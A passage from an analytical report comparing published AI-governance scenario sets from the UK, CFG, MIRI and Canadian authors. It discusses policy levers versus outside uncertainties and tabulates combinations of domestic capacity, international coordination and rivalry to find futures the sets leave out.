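The 2026 UK set mentions foreign governments mostly in its sections on who controls advanced AI. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government influences its leading AI companies through various policies without owning them. One scenario has the highest cooperation score and the other the lowest, so American control over companies evidently does not rise with cooperation in this set. But no two scenarios differ only in how firmly the United States regulates.

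Whether a law is a policy choice or an outside uncertainty depends on who is using the scenarios. The office hopes its set will also help other governments, but an American official would find her own government's choices already fixed in the scenarios. European officials would have the same difficulty with Silicon Blackmail, because CFG has already decided that American companies leave after the EU tightens enforcement.

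Even within one government, a department may not control the policy it depends on. The Department of Health and Social Care can change how hospitals buy AI, but it cannot set the budget of every regulator that checks the technology. Some British regulation is therefore an outside uncertainty for the department too.

The Canadian list of responses errs in the other direction by treating international cooperation as a lever. Canada can propose an agreement but cannot make the United States and China sign it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota partly recognise this, since they recommend that other governments prepare the foundations of an agreement if the leading AI powers are unwilling. Canada would need different plans for willing and unwilling powers, so their willingness should be one of the variables.

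### Mixed futures that the sets leave out

The table matches the eight combinations of domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry with the closest published scenarios. Some matches are rough because the scenarios were not built on these variables.

| Domestic capacity | Coordination | Rivalry | Closest published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | CFG's Licensed Utopia, MIRI's Off Switch and Halt |
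| High | High | High | CFG's Unstable Pause and Multipolar World, the UK's Augmented Growth |
| High | Low | Low | CFG's The Agent Economy, in part |
| High | Low | High | MIRI's US National Project, CFG's Hot War |
| Low | High | Low | None |
| Low | High | High | None |
| Low | Low | Low | CFG's A Bright Winter, apart from its trade war |
| Low | Low | High | CFG's Take-off |

Hot War's place in the fourth row depends on what domestic capacity means. In that scenario, the US and Chinese governments closely control their AI projects but use that control for military advantage. If capacity means the ability to protect the public from unsafe AI, Hot War belongs in the last row.

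None of the sets appears to include a scenario in which governments reach an international agreement but cannot control their own developers. The UK's Augmented Growth comes close. Countries in it only partly follow the wider safety standards, but the reasons are fear of losing strategic advantage and suspicions of cheating, not weak regulators. In Licensed Utopia, the treaty countries avoid the problem by expanding the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce their rules through audits and on-site inspections.

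Writers may overlook a future in which a treaty exists but no one can enforce it, because a treaty seems to imply enforcement. The Singapore Agreement in Intelligence Rising is a counterexample. An official who wanted to test how the new US–China incident channel would work if developers failed to report incidents would have to write her own scenario.
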